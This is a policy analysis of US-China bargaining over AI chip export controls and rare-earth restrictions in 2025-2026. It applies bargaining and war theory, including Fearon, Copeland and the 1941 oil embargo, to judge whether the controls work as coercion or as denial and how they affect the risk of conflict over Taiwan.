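The first exchange grew out of a tariff dispute. After President Trump announced very high tariffs on 2 April 2025, Beijing began to require export licences for several rare earths, and shipments slowed at once. The same month, Washington restricted the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia made for China. Negotiators reached a truce in Geneva in May, but it soon nearly collapsed. According to CSIS, China stopped exporting rare earths to all countries in mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips.

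Washington answered with new controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. John Larkin, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, writes in AmCham China's *Escalate or Stabilize?* that Washington also revoked the visas of Chinese students. Ethane has no obvious military use, so the package looks designed to cause pain. The software controls could have served strategic denial, but Washington lifted them within weeks.

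In London in June, the two sides agreed to undo much of this, with each side's steps conditional on the other's. China promised to license rare-earth exports to American companies and to speed up its procedures. The United States agreed to lift the new controls, restore the suspended licences, process applications for the H20 and welcome Chinese students. CSIS says Washington also agreed, at least implicitly, not to issue new export controls on China.

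Larkin includes the H20 among the goods that Washington halted after Geneva, but the restriction dates from April, before there was a Geneva agreement to enforce. Washington therefore probably gave up a restriction it had not imposed for use in these talks. The accounts from CSIS and Larkin both support Lutnick's description of the chip as part of an exchange for magnets, an exchange Bessent had ruled out.

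Neither side delivered quickly, and Larkin reports that companies kept waiting for rare-earth licences from Beijing and H20 licences from Washington. The software curbs also led Beijing to move funding to Chinese makers of chip-design tools, and according to CSIS its urgency did not fade when Washington withdrew the curbs. A future threat to cut off the same software would probably worry Beijing less.

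### A share of Nvidia's revenue

In August 2025 Washington offered the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD licences to resume selling AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, if they paid 15 percent of the revenue to the US Treasury. According to Bauerle Danzman, Trump first demanded 20 percent but accepted 15 after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The other party to this deal was Nvidia, a Californian company, and Beijing promised nothing. The H20 is therefore hard to classify, because China had obtained the chip's release in June as part of the exchange for rare-earth licences, and two months later Nvidia had to pay for it as well.

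### The affiliates rule and Busan

The London truce held through the summer. Washington added few Chinese companies to the Entity List and held back the affiliates rule. In mid-September it listed 23 more, and Beijing responded with an anti-dumping investigation into some American chips and an inquiry into US policy towards the Chinese chip industry. The talks continued and produced a framework agreement on TikTok the same month.

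On 29 September Washington issued the affiliates rule after all, closing a gap by covering companies at least half owned by listed ones. CNAS says the rule could have covered more than 20,000 Chinese organisations.

About two weeks later Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths. Like the American foreign direct product rule, they would have applied to goods made in other countries, if those goods contained Chinese rare earths. Beijing also copied the 50 percent ownership test.

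Around the Busan summit at the end of October, Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and Beijing suspended these new provisions for the same period. The two steps were clearly linked, but each government mainly gave up what it had announced in the previous five weeks. This left US export controls roughly as they had been on 28 September. CSIS does not list China's original April licence requirement among the measures Beijing suspended.

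Washington also made a less visible concession. CSIS found in 2026 that, since Busan, Washington had in effect paused every export control action that might affect China. Such a pause weakens denial because buyers keep finding loopholes in the old limits, and officials have to keep closing them.

Beijing was only partly responsible for the pause. In February 2026, the administration withdrew a draft rule on global chip sales within weeks of circulating it, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). The paper cites a former official who thought the likely reason was disagreement within the administration.

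### The H200

The largest easing of chip controls came without a visible Chinese concession. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more capable chip than the H20, in return for 25 percent of the sales revenue. He gave a financial reason for the decision, saying the United States was "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value".

BIS wrote the change into its rules in January 2026 by moving such chips to case-by-case review. Besides the conditions on American supply, testing and remote use, Esposito and Sergi describe a cap on shipments to China at half of domestic US sales and a 25 percent tariff on each shipment. The testing requirement makes the tariff legally possible. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so those sent to an American laboratory for testing before going to China enter the United States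 as imports, which Washington can tax.

Half of US sales is a generous limit for a policy of denial. If Chinese companies had bought the full amount, American buyers would have received only twice as many of these chips as Chinese buyers. When computing power triples every year, a twofold advantage puts Chinese buyers about eight months behind. The actual gap would have been longer, because American companies could also buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the policy did not allow to be sold to China.

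Chinese technology companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. The number delivered is unclear, but sales seem to have fallen far short of the orders. Beijing reportedly indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional cases, and Chinese concerns that Nvidia could track the hardware caused further friction. By early December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter, an annual rate of just under $10 billion and about a fifth of Huang's earlier estimate of the Chinese market's potential value.

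Beijing's reluctance made the H200 less useful for bargaining, because a government is unlikely to make large concessions for access that it then withholds from its own companies. Some of the reluctance may have been feigned, however, since a government that looks uninterested can often get better terms.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the September meeting took place during a debate in Washington over AI export controls, and that leading Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump.

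The November meeting in Shenzhen left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Washington had tightened its controls three days earlier by announcing the rule on remote access. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the talks also covered about $60 billion of tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm goods.

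BigGo Finance also reports that the two sides agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January 2027. A one-year suspension dating from Busan would have expired in November 2026, so they seem to have extended at least part of it. Analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, thought that the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would strain the truce.

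On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Trump told reporters, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." He added that China would make its own chips if the United States did not sell it any. Earlier, when a reporter asked whether he might ease the export bans after meeting Xi, he answered that they were discussing "a very comprehensive deal". AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026) reports both remarks.

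The preference for older chips sounds like a limit that would hold regardless of what Beijing did, and it matches the policy on the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. But the talk of a comprehensive deal suggests that the limit might be negotiable. A Chinese negotiator who heard both remarks would have had trouble working out what China could gain from a concession.

### Bargain, retreat or revenue

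The table lists the main releases of these two years.

| Release | Item | Restricted since | What Washington received | Linked to a Chinese step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Chip-design software, ethane, suspended licences | May 2025 | A promise of rare-earth licences | Yes |
| June 2025 | H20 licences | April 2025 | Part of the same promise | Probably, though Bessent had ruled it out |
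| August 2025 | H20 sales on new terms | April 2025 | 15 percent of the revenue | No |
| October 2025 | Affiliates rule, for one year | September 2025 | Suspension of China's newest rare-earth rules | Yes |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 licences, case by case | The 2022 limits, as later revised | 25 percent of the value | None visible |

The June and October exchanges have many features of successful bargaining. Washington wanted rare earths, had restrictions it could lift quickly, and received specific promises from Beijing in return. Apart from the H20, the United States gave up few long-standing restrictions.

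But China had imposed its rare-earth restrictions in response to American tariffs and then to the affiliates rule. The United States was resolving problems that its own measures had triggered, so it gained mainly compared with the worst weeks of the dispute. The bargaining formula predicts no net concession when both sides would lose about equally from a continued dispute, and the Busan outcome fits fairly well. In June the United States also made a concession on the H20, which suggests that it had slightly more to lose than China.

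CNAS describes Busan as a retreat. It says China's rare-earth controls forced the United States to pause the affiliates rule, and that Beijing, which used to respond to American controls with restraint, now retaliates sharply. Whether Busan was a retreat depends largely on why Washington issued the rule. If officials wanted something to trade, suspending the rule achieved their aim, but if they wanted to close the gap in the Entity List, Chinese pressure made them reopen it. The evidence favours the second possibility, because the rule addressed a known weakness and there is no sign that Washington offered beforehand to withhold it in exchange for concessions. In that case, China successfully coerced the United States: it threatened serious harm, and withdrew the threat once Washington changed its policy.

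Neither of these interpretations explains the H200 licences. Bauerle Danzman offers a third, that the administration was "auctioning access to the highest bidder". A government that sells licences is neither asking China to change its conduct nor trying very hard to limit China's computing power. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, as one would expect if companies believed that access to the president determined who could export.

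Bauerle Danzman suggests that this administration makes deals partly to enrich insiders. Her example is an agreement that Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff brokered in May 2025 to lift chip restrictions on a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Around the same time, an investment firm with the same chairman as the company bought $2 billion of digital currency from a venture whose co-founders include Trump, Witkoff and their sons. The timing is troubling, but it does not prove that one deal paid for the other, and we can learn little about China from this case.

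Revenue also does not fully explain the China policy. The government capped H200 shipments, which limited how much it could collect, and the president did not mind if no chips were shipped at all. Even if Nvidia had sold $50 billion of chips a year, the government's quarter share would have been a small part of the federal budget.

In the April 2026 CNAS review, Emily Kilcrease found that most reversals had been unilateral decisions driven by domestic interests, without demonstrable changes in Chinese behaviour. By a simple count this looks too strong, since three of the five releases in the table were probably part of an exchange with Beijing. The finding holds up better if the releases are weighted by their importance to China's computing power. The H200 was easily the most powerful item, and China did nothing visible in return for it. Even in the linked cases, Beijing mainly relaxed its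 own recent restrictions and offered nothing on military-civil fusion, its nuclear build-up or the other concerns that BIS had cited in 2022.

Domestic politics also influenced the tightening. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November 2026 rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. Senators later questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

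This is a poor bargaining position. Beijing already has a reason to hold out because lobbying might bring relief, and complying protects it less if a scandal can tighten the controls. Suppose that lobbying lowers China's chance of facing the controls from 0.9 to 0.7 if it refuses, and that scandals raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.4 if it complies. If the controls would do China 100 units of harm, the largest concession it would make falls from 80 units to 30.

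### Whether to trade security controls at all

Many members of Congress believe security controls should never be part of a negotiation. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said the most advanced American AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December 2026 that the door to China must be locked and the key thrown away. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should have American AI technology (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

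The patriotic argument for this position is weaker than CSIS's argument about what happens to the controls after the first trade. When Washington gives up a measure it once called essential to national security, other governments have reason to doubt that it ever was. Allies already have to worry that Washington will drop shared restrictions, and they also suspect that its next proposal serves American commercial interests. Foreign customers start redesigning their products to avoid American parts.

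Busan gave Beijing an incentive to impose new restrictions just to trade them away. A firm refusal to discuss security controls would also remove that incentive, if Washington could endure the restrictions long enough for Beijing to believe the refusal.

Such a refusal would still allow deals. China imposed its rare-earth controls of April 2025 in response to tariffs, so Washington could have offered lower tariffs and kept the H20 out of the negotiations. The talks might then have taken longer, at a time when China had stopped exporting rare earths.

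One argument for trading chip controls for rare earths is that rare earths are worth a great deal to American industry, while an older chip may add little to what a Chinese company can already buy at home. Larkin therefore suggests that Washington review its limits on semiconductors and adjust them to China's current capabilities.

Timing strengthens this argument. A government that expects Chinese firms to produce an equally good product in quantity next year would do better to trade the control now, while it still has value. Chatham House's claim that chips are not a permanent chokepoint seems to support this reasoning, although Chatham House faults both administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. It would rather spread controls over several layers, including the computing power used to train large models, cloud access, and the use of finished models.

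Larkin also observes that the 2025 talks survived several breakdowns, which suggests that both governments valued a deal. He runs a trade consultancy and was writing for an American chamber of commerce in China, so he has an interest in easier trade, but the observation is accurate.

Trading away chip controls is riskier when officials misjudge the harm the chips could do. Matt Pottinger warned Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", from nuclear weapons design to autonomous drones. If he is right, no plausible quantity of rare earths would justify the sales. Beijing can also keep a promise to Washington and still disrupt the same supply chain by restricting exports to another country. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan, which processes Chinese rare earths for American defence and chip companies. CSIS reports that China's rare-earth shipments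 to Japan fell by 78 percent in the first two months.

The argument for trading away controls is most convincing for measures like the ethane curbs, which protected nothing, and least convincing for lithography machines, which would help China replace American chips for good. The H20 and H200 chips fall in between. CSIS proposes that the two governments negotiate the rules for using export controls, such as how a company gets on or off a list, how officials check who is using the goods, and how far one country's controls may apply in other countries. They could make progress on these questions without changing the limits on chips.

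### The bills in Congress

Some legislators want to take decisions about chip exports away from the president. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before exporting them, but Congress dropped it from the final text after the White House objected and Nvidia lobbied against it. Another proposal, the SAFE Chips Act, would keep the existing chip restrictions in place for 30 months.

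Supporters of stricter controls made more progress in 2026. In January the House voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to rented computing power. In July Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act included in the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing condemned the plan to put this and two other chip measures in the bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains.

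Scott endorsed the measures on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) says it was the first time he had signalled his support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Faisal reports that his was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures now have a good chance of becoming law. Their main provisions, as Faisal describes them, are these:

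| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department make rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips or checking stocks of them |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to adopt matching controls |

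These laws would help strategic denial. Chinese buyers could no longer hope that a summit or a lobbying campaign would bring them Blackwell chips in the next year and a half, and allies would have less reason to fear that Washington would soon abandon the policy. The MATCH Act would do the most in the long run, because it covers deep ultraviolet lithography, which SMIC uses to make its best chips. Esposito and Sergi report that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024. Negotiators have softened the bill's complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so that ASML could ask for American permission to maintain them.

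The MATCH Act would also coerce allies. It sets a clear demand and a deadline, and the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to suppliers whose governments did not comply. Washington put similar pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments after October 2022, but this time Congress would make the threat, and in public.

The effects on bargaining with China are mostly negative. While the Blackwell ban lasted, a president could not offer those chips in a deal, just as Reagan could not offer South Africa sanctions relief for nuclear concessions alone after Congress had legislated. The ban's minimum term does not depend on what China does, so it gives Beijing no reason to change its conduct. The bills may have been more useful to a negotiator before Congress agreed on them, because Trump could warn Xi that legislators would act if the two leaders did not reach a deal.

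A law could still make later negotiations clearer by showing Beijing which controls a president cannot trade away, but it would leave him with less to offer. The best chip he could release would be the H200, subject to a 30-day review by Congress, and Beijing has so far been reluctant to let its companies buy it.

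## How each goal affects retaliation and the risk of war

A target of coercion can end the dispute by giving in, so it mostly contests the terms. When the goal is denial, no concession would restore supply, but the target can adapt to the cutoff, retaliate against the sender, or act before it falls further behind. The two goals therefore tend to provoke retaliation at different times and carry different risks of war.

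### What each goal predicts

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that leaves both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why states sometimes fight anyway. Two of the reasons he gives are that each state knows its own resolve better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it, and that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain. Coercion mainly raises the problem of judging resolve, while denial mainly raises the problem of commitment.

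A government that demands a concession by a certain date doesn't know how much harm the target will tolerate, and the target doesn't know how long the government will hold out while its own companies lose sales. Both can find out by waiting, and both gain from looking tougher than they are. Retaliation should therefore cluster around demands and deadlines, and threats should often be larger than either side wants to carry out. In spring 2025, American and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods reached 125 to 145 percent, which according to CNAS would have prevented most trade, before the two governments negotiated them down.

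A policy of denial sets no deadline for the target to respond. Losing access to advanced chips does little harm in the first month, but the harm builds up over years. The target will therefore probably spend money on substitutes and smuggling before it risks a confrontation. If it does retaliate to get the controls lifted, it is then coercing the sender, and its demands and deadlines can lead to a crisis that the sender never planned.

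The compliance condition then applies to the sender. Suppose the controls are worth 40 to Washington, and Chinese retaliation is certain to cost it 60 while they last. If Washington sees a 0.2 chance of retaliation even after it lifts the controls, lifting them saves an expected 48, which is more than the controls are worth. If it puts that chance at 0.4, lifting them saves only 36, so it does better to keep the controls and endure the retaliation. Beijing therefore needs to give a believable assurance that retaliation will end if the controls are lifted, just as Washington needs to give one when it is the coercer.

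### Acting before the balance shifts

The commitment problem explains why a state might start a war that it could have avoided. Let *V* be the value of what two states dispute, *w*₁ the target's chance of winning a war now, *w*₂ its chance once denial has taken effect, and *c* the cost of war to each side. If the two states bargain and share equally what they save by not fighting, the target can expect *w*₁*V* from a settlement now and *w*₂*V* from one later. Fighting now gives it *w*₁*V* − *c*. It would rather fight now than settle later if

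(*w*₁ − *w*₂)*V* > *c*

Suppose *V* is 100 and *c* is 15. If the target expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.4, it loses 10 by waiting and stays at peace. If it expects a fall to 0.3, it loses 20 by waiting, so it attacks. Both states would be better off if they could fix today's terms permanently, but the rising state would have no reason to honour them after the balance had shifted. In Fearon's account, the declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

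Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that this danger comes from shifts in power that are large and fast compared with the cost of fighting. When power shifts slowly, the declining state loses little by waiting another year, and the two sides can keep adjusting their terms.

Denial does not always create such a shift, because it can slow a rising power's growth without reversing it. Suppose China's chance of winning a war over Taiwan would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 without chip controls, but only to 0.55 with them. China would still have reason to wait, and the United States would have less reason to act before China overtakes it. This is the best argument that denial can reduce the risk of war.

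The argument fails if AI gives the leading country a sudden and decisive military advantage. A Chinese government that believed this might expect its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 within a year or two, so it would lose 40 by waiting. It would then prefer war even if fighting meant losing 30. The same belief makes a short delay most valuable to Washington and would make denial most dangerous. The danger depends more on whether Chinese leaders hold this belief than on whether it is true.

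Nuclear weapons limit the danger by raising *c*, the cost of war. A state with a 0.5 chance of winning can lose at most 50 by waiting, so a war that costs more than 50 is never worth fighting, however fast the balance shifts. But this deters leaders only if they expect the fighting to become that costly. They might wrongly think they could keep a blockade or the sabotage of a few data centres below that level.

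### Expecting to lose trade

Liberal theorists say trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists say dependence makes a state vulnerable, and so more willing to fight for control of what it needs. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that trade can have either effect, depending on whether the target's leaders expect it to continue.

Let *B* be what a state gains from trade, *A* the harm it suffers if the trade stops, and *q* the chance that it continues. The state then expects peace to be worth

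*qB* − (1 − *q*)*A*

If *B* is 40 and *A* is 60, peace is worth 30 when *q* is 0.9 and −30 when *q* is 0.3. When *q* is 0.3, leaders might prefer a war they expected to cost 20. Coercion and denial both lower *q*, but a coerced state can raise it again by complying.

In this model, domestic substitutes make war less attractive. If they reduced *A* from 60 to 15, peace would be worth slightly more than zero even with *q* at 0.3. The risk of war is greatest while a state still depends on foreign supply but no longer expects it to return, which roughly describes China's position in advanced chips. But advanced chips are only a small part of what China trades with the United States and its allies. A war would also endanger the rest of that trade, so *q* for chips alone is a poor measure of what Chinese leaders expect from peace.

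### The oil embargo of 1941

Copeland's cases include Japan, whose attack on Pearl Harbor is the example usually used to warn against cutting off a rival's supplies. CNAS mentions the attack as a case where economic warfare may have backfired.

In mid-1941 Japan got roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington had already restricted aviation fuel and scrap metal, but President Roosevelt let ordinary oil exports continue because he feared that a full cutoff would lead Japan to invade the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, he froze Japan's assets. Japan then needed American permission to pay for oil, and officials in Washington did not give it. Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed restrictions too. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop the oil completely.

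The embargo was coercion because the United States had terms. In a note of 26 November, Secretary of State Cordell Hull asked Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina, and offered to unfreeze its assets and negotiate a trade agreement. The demand was enormous, since Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China for four years. Japanese leaders also doubted that one concession would be enough. In October, Tojo Hideki, then war minister, had warned the cabinet that yielding on China would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea.

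Japan's oil stocks gave its leaders a deadline. Nagano Osami, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor at the end of July that the stocks would last two years, or eighteen months if Japan went to war. Japanese planners also expected American shipbuilding to reduce their navy's relative strength from about 70 percent of the American navy's in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. The case shows how a cutoff can make a government that already fears decline feel that it has to decide quickly. It does not establish that the loss of oil alone caused the war, because the naval balance would have shifted against Japan without any embargo.

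Chip controls create much less urgency than the oil embargo on Japan did. A warship stops when it runs out of fuel, but a GPU in a Chinese data centre keeps working after the supplier stops selling new ones. China keeps adding chips of its own, but falls behind because others add them faster. It can also still buy most older chips, whereas the embargo threatened everything in Japan's armed forces that ran on oil.

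Japan could hope to capture the oil it lacked, because an army can seize an oilfield and repair the wells. But a country that seized a TSMC fab would still need spare parts, chemicals and engineers from the countries that had cut it off.

The chip controls are worse than the oil embargo on Japan in one respect. The United States gave Japan written conditions for getting its oil back, but it has never given China a comparable list for advanced chips.

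### Taiwan

People who worry about a Chinese attack on Taiwan disagree about whether the chip controls have made one more or less likely.

The first argument is that export controls weaken the "silicon shield", the protection against attack that Taiwan's fabs are supposed to provide. TSMC is no longer allowed to make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, so China would lose less than before if a war destroyed the fabs. China might even gain ground on the United States, because Nvidia relies on TSMC. The United States has about 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China, according to Epoch AI's October figures. If American computing power stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in just under three years.

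That calculation overstates China's position. CNAS notes that TSMC is building cutting-edge fabs in the United States, so American supply would not stop completely. Chinese fabs would probably lose foreign parts and servicing as soon as a war began, and might not be able to double their output. China would also lose the older chips it still imports from Taiwan.

The opposing argument is that worse computing may leave an army with worse weapons and planning, making it less likely to win and so less likely to attack. This is the usual case for denying technology to a military rival. It is more convincing for the long run, because an invasion in the next few years would depend mostly on ships, missiles and aircraft that China already has.

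Neither argument shows that chips would decide whether Xi attacks Taiwan, and even Pottinger doubts that they would. If Xi were undecided, the controls could still have a marginal effect, depending on why he was hesitating. If he doubted that his forces could win, controls that weakened them would add to his doubt. But if he feared losing access to Taiwanese chips, a lasting cutoff would already have removed part of that fear.

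### How China's retaliation grew

China has so far retaliated economically, and its early responses were mild. Medeiros and Polk (2025), in *China's New Economic Weapons*, say four shocks between 2019 and 2022 changed how China responds. When Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Chinese officials had no legal means of doing the same to an American company. Two weeks later the commerce ministry announced an Unreliable Entity List, but it did not publish detailed rules until September 2020 or list any companies until February 2023. The first two companies it listed were Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon missile unit, neither of which did business in mainland China.

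Beijing built up its legal powers in the meantime. Its Export Control Law of 2020 allowed it to restrict exports on national security grounds and to retaliate against other countries' controls, according to *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (Kumar, 2026), a study from the Indian think tank Takshashila. An Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. Medeiros and Polk say its main purpose was to give a legal basis to sanctions that Beijing had already imposed. Earlier that year, Beijing had sanctioned at least 61 people and ten organisations, mostly in disputes over Hong Kong and Xinjiang.

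The other two shocks were the Western sanctions on Russia and the American chip controls of October 2022. Medeiros and Polk call the chip controls a watershed because they led Beijing to make export controls central to its own economic coercion.

China's first responses came in 2023. In March, regulators opened a security review of Micron, the American memory maker, and in May they told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. In July, the commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and military equipment, would need licences from August. A licence requirement lets the ministry decide later which buyers to refuse, even if it stops no sales at first.

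Beijing went further in December 2024, after BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the American controls again. The Chinese commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", and ordered stricter checks on graphite. About a week after the American announcement, China's market regulator reopened Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which it had approved in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. Kumar points out that American controls had since prevented Nvidia from fully meeting that condition.

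In January 2025 the ministry put 21 American defence companies on the Unreliable Entity List in three batches. The exchange of rare-earth controls and the affiliates rule came later that year. In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued further regulations that allow the government to punish foreigners who help enforce other countries' restrictions on China or harm its supply chains.

This record fits the prediction that denial provokes little retaliation at first, but a simpler explanation is that China became better able to retaliate. The October 2022 controls hurt Chinese chipmaking far more than the affiliates rule could in the few weeks before Washington suspended it, yet they drew a weaker response. By 2025 China had the laws and lists it needed, and some practice in using them. Its response seems to have depended at least as much on this ability as on how badly Washington had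 hurt it.

### The goals of China's own controls

Kumar argues that Beijing's measures began as compellence and now also aim to deny others a capability. In his view, China cannot withhold minerals forever, because its exporters would lose sales and high prices would attract new suppliers from other countries that know how to refine the minerals.

The December 2024 order serves both goals. Its second clause banned exports of gallium and the other materials to the United States, and Beijing suspended it in November 2025 as part of the truce, which fits coercion. The first clause bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users and for military purposes. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that this clause has stayed in force throughout. It looks like strategic denial because it survived the truce and applies only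 to military users and purposes, although Beijing might still trade it away for a larger concession.

China also restricts the export of know-how. A catalogue it revised in 2025 bars companies from exporting certain technologies for processing rare earths and making magnets. A regulation in force since July 2026 bars outbound investment that would transfer prohibited technology. Kumar calls this "denial by delay and dissuasion" and says Beijing uses it to preserve its ability to compel. The approach resembles the proposal that Washington sell China chips but not the machines that make them. In both cases, the supplier withholds the means of production so that it can later threaten to cut off the product.

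Medeiros and Polk saw signs of a similar change by early 2025. They suggest that Beijing may be moving from retaliation towards economic security goals of its own, such as keeping other countries dependent on certain Chinese technologies.

If they are right, some Chinese controls would remain even if Washington lifted all of its own. Kumar goes further, arguing that no amount of Western de-escalation will stop China from using economic coercion. He cites its treatment of countries that had imposed no controls on it. After Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office under the name "Taiwan" in 2021, Chinese customs officials obstructed Lithuanian goods, and Lithuania's exports to China fell by 91 percent by the end of the year. China also imposed duties of up to 218 percent on Australian wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19.

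These cases show that Beijing coerces smaller countries over political disputes. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat the United States, which can hurt China in return. In the Australian case, Beijing removed the duties once relations had improved, so de-escalation had some effect even there.

### November 2026

The American rule on remote access to advanced chips is the most recent test of how China responds to denial. The rule counts as denial by the criteria used for the 2022 controls, because BIS did not name anything China could do to have it lifted.

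China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the same day that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The commerce ministry's June protest against an earlier American move to close loopholes, quoted in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), was milder and contained no threat.

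A week later Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban end as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The wider trade truce expires on 10 January.

In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stressed that the extension lasts only two months and leaves China's general licensing requirements in place.

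Two Chinese scholars interviewed for The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) described the extension as a way to keep options open. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and could still act later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

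Zhao's remark describes a deterrent threat. Beijing gave Washington a reason not to issue a stricter rule, though it did not make Washington withdraw the existing one. Restoring the ban at once would have left Beijing with less to threaten. But because the extension is short, American companies that depend on gallium cannot count on supply after January. They have good reason to keep looking for other sources, and each new source weakens the threat.

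Beijing had other reasons for restraint. The Straits Times reports that Xi wanted stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and appeared to be relying on his personal relationship with Trump, whom he was due to meet again in December. Zhou said Beijing recognised that different American agencies had "different practices", which allowed it to blame the rule on someone other than the president. That reading was generous to Trump, since BIS had announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

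Chinese officials may also be waiting to see how much harm the rule does. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Losing a third of its computing power without being able to replace it would put China about four and a half months further behind, assuming computing power triples each year. That would be a serious loss for companies such as Tencent, but far less serious than a navy running out of oil. The actual loss will depend on enforcement. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement for the five countries with a high risk of diversion exempts qualifying American-owned buyers, as long as exporters report the transactions.

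The episode shows that Beijing does not automatically answer a new act of denial with its strongest measure. But Beijing extended the suspension only five days after the rule took effect, which is too soon to show that China has accepted the rule. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that Beijing had announced steps against American restrictions in August, so restraint was not its policy all year.

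January will provide better evidence of whether Beijing will adapt or retaliate. If Washington enforces the rule strictly and renews the truce, and Beijing still leaves the minerals ban suspended, that would suggest Beijing has chosen to adapt. If Beijing restores the ban, the reason may be hard to identify, because it could be retaliating instead against the new tariffs Washington said on 25 November that it was planning, including one of 20 percent on Chinese goods.

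### Staying below the threshold

Emily Kilcrease suggests in the CNAS review that denial may last longer if Washington designs it not to provoke a strong Chinese response. She bases this on the affiliates rule, which Washington had to pause. She adds that China also dominates mainstream chips, chip packaging and the assembly of electronic goods, so the United States would not necessarily win an all-out economic war.

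Powell's argument about slow shifts in power supports her view, since a rival that loses a little each year has less reason to take a large risk in any one year. The events of November also fit her view so far. A rule aimed at one way around the existing controls led to a threat, whereas an earlier rule that extended the Entity List to thousands of firms at once had led to global restrictions on rare earths.

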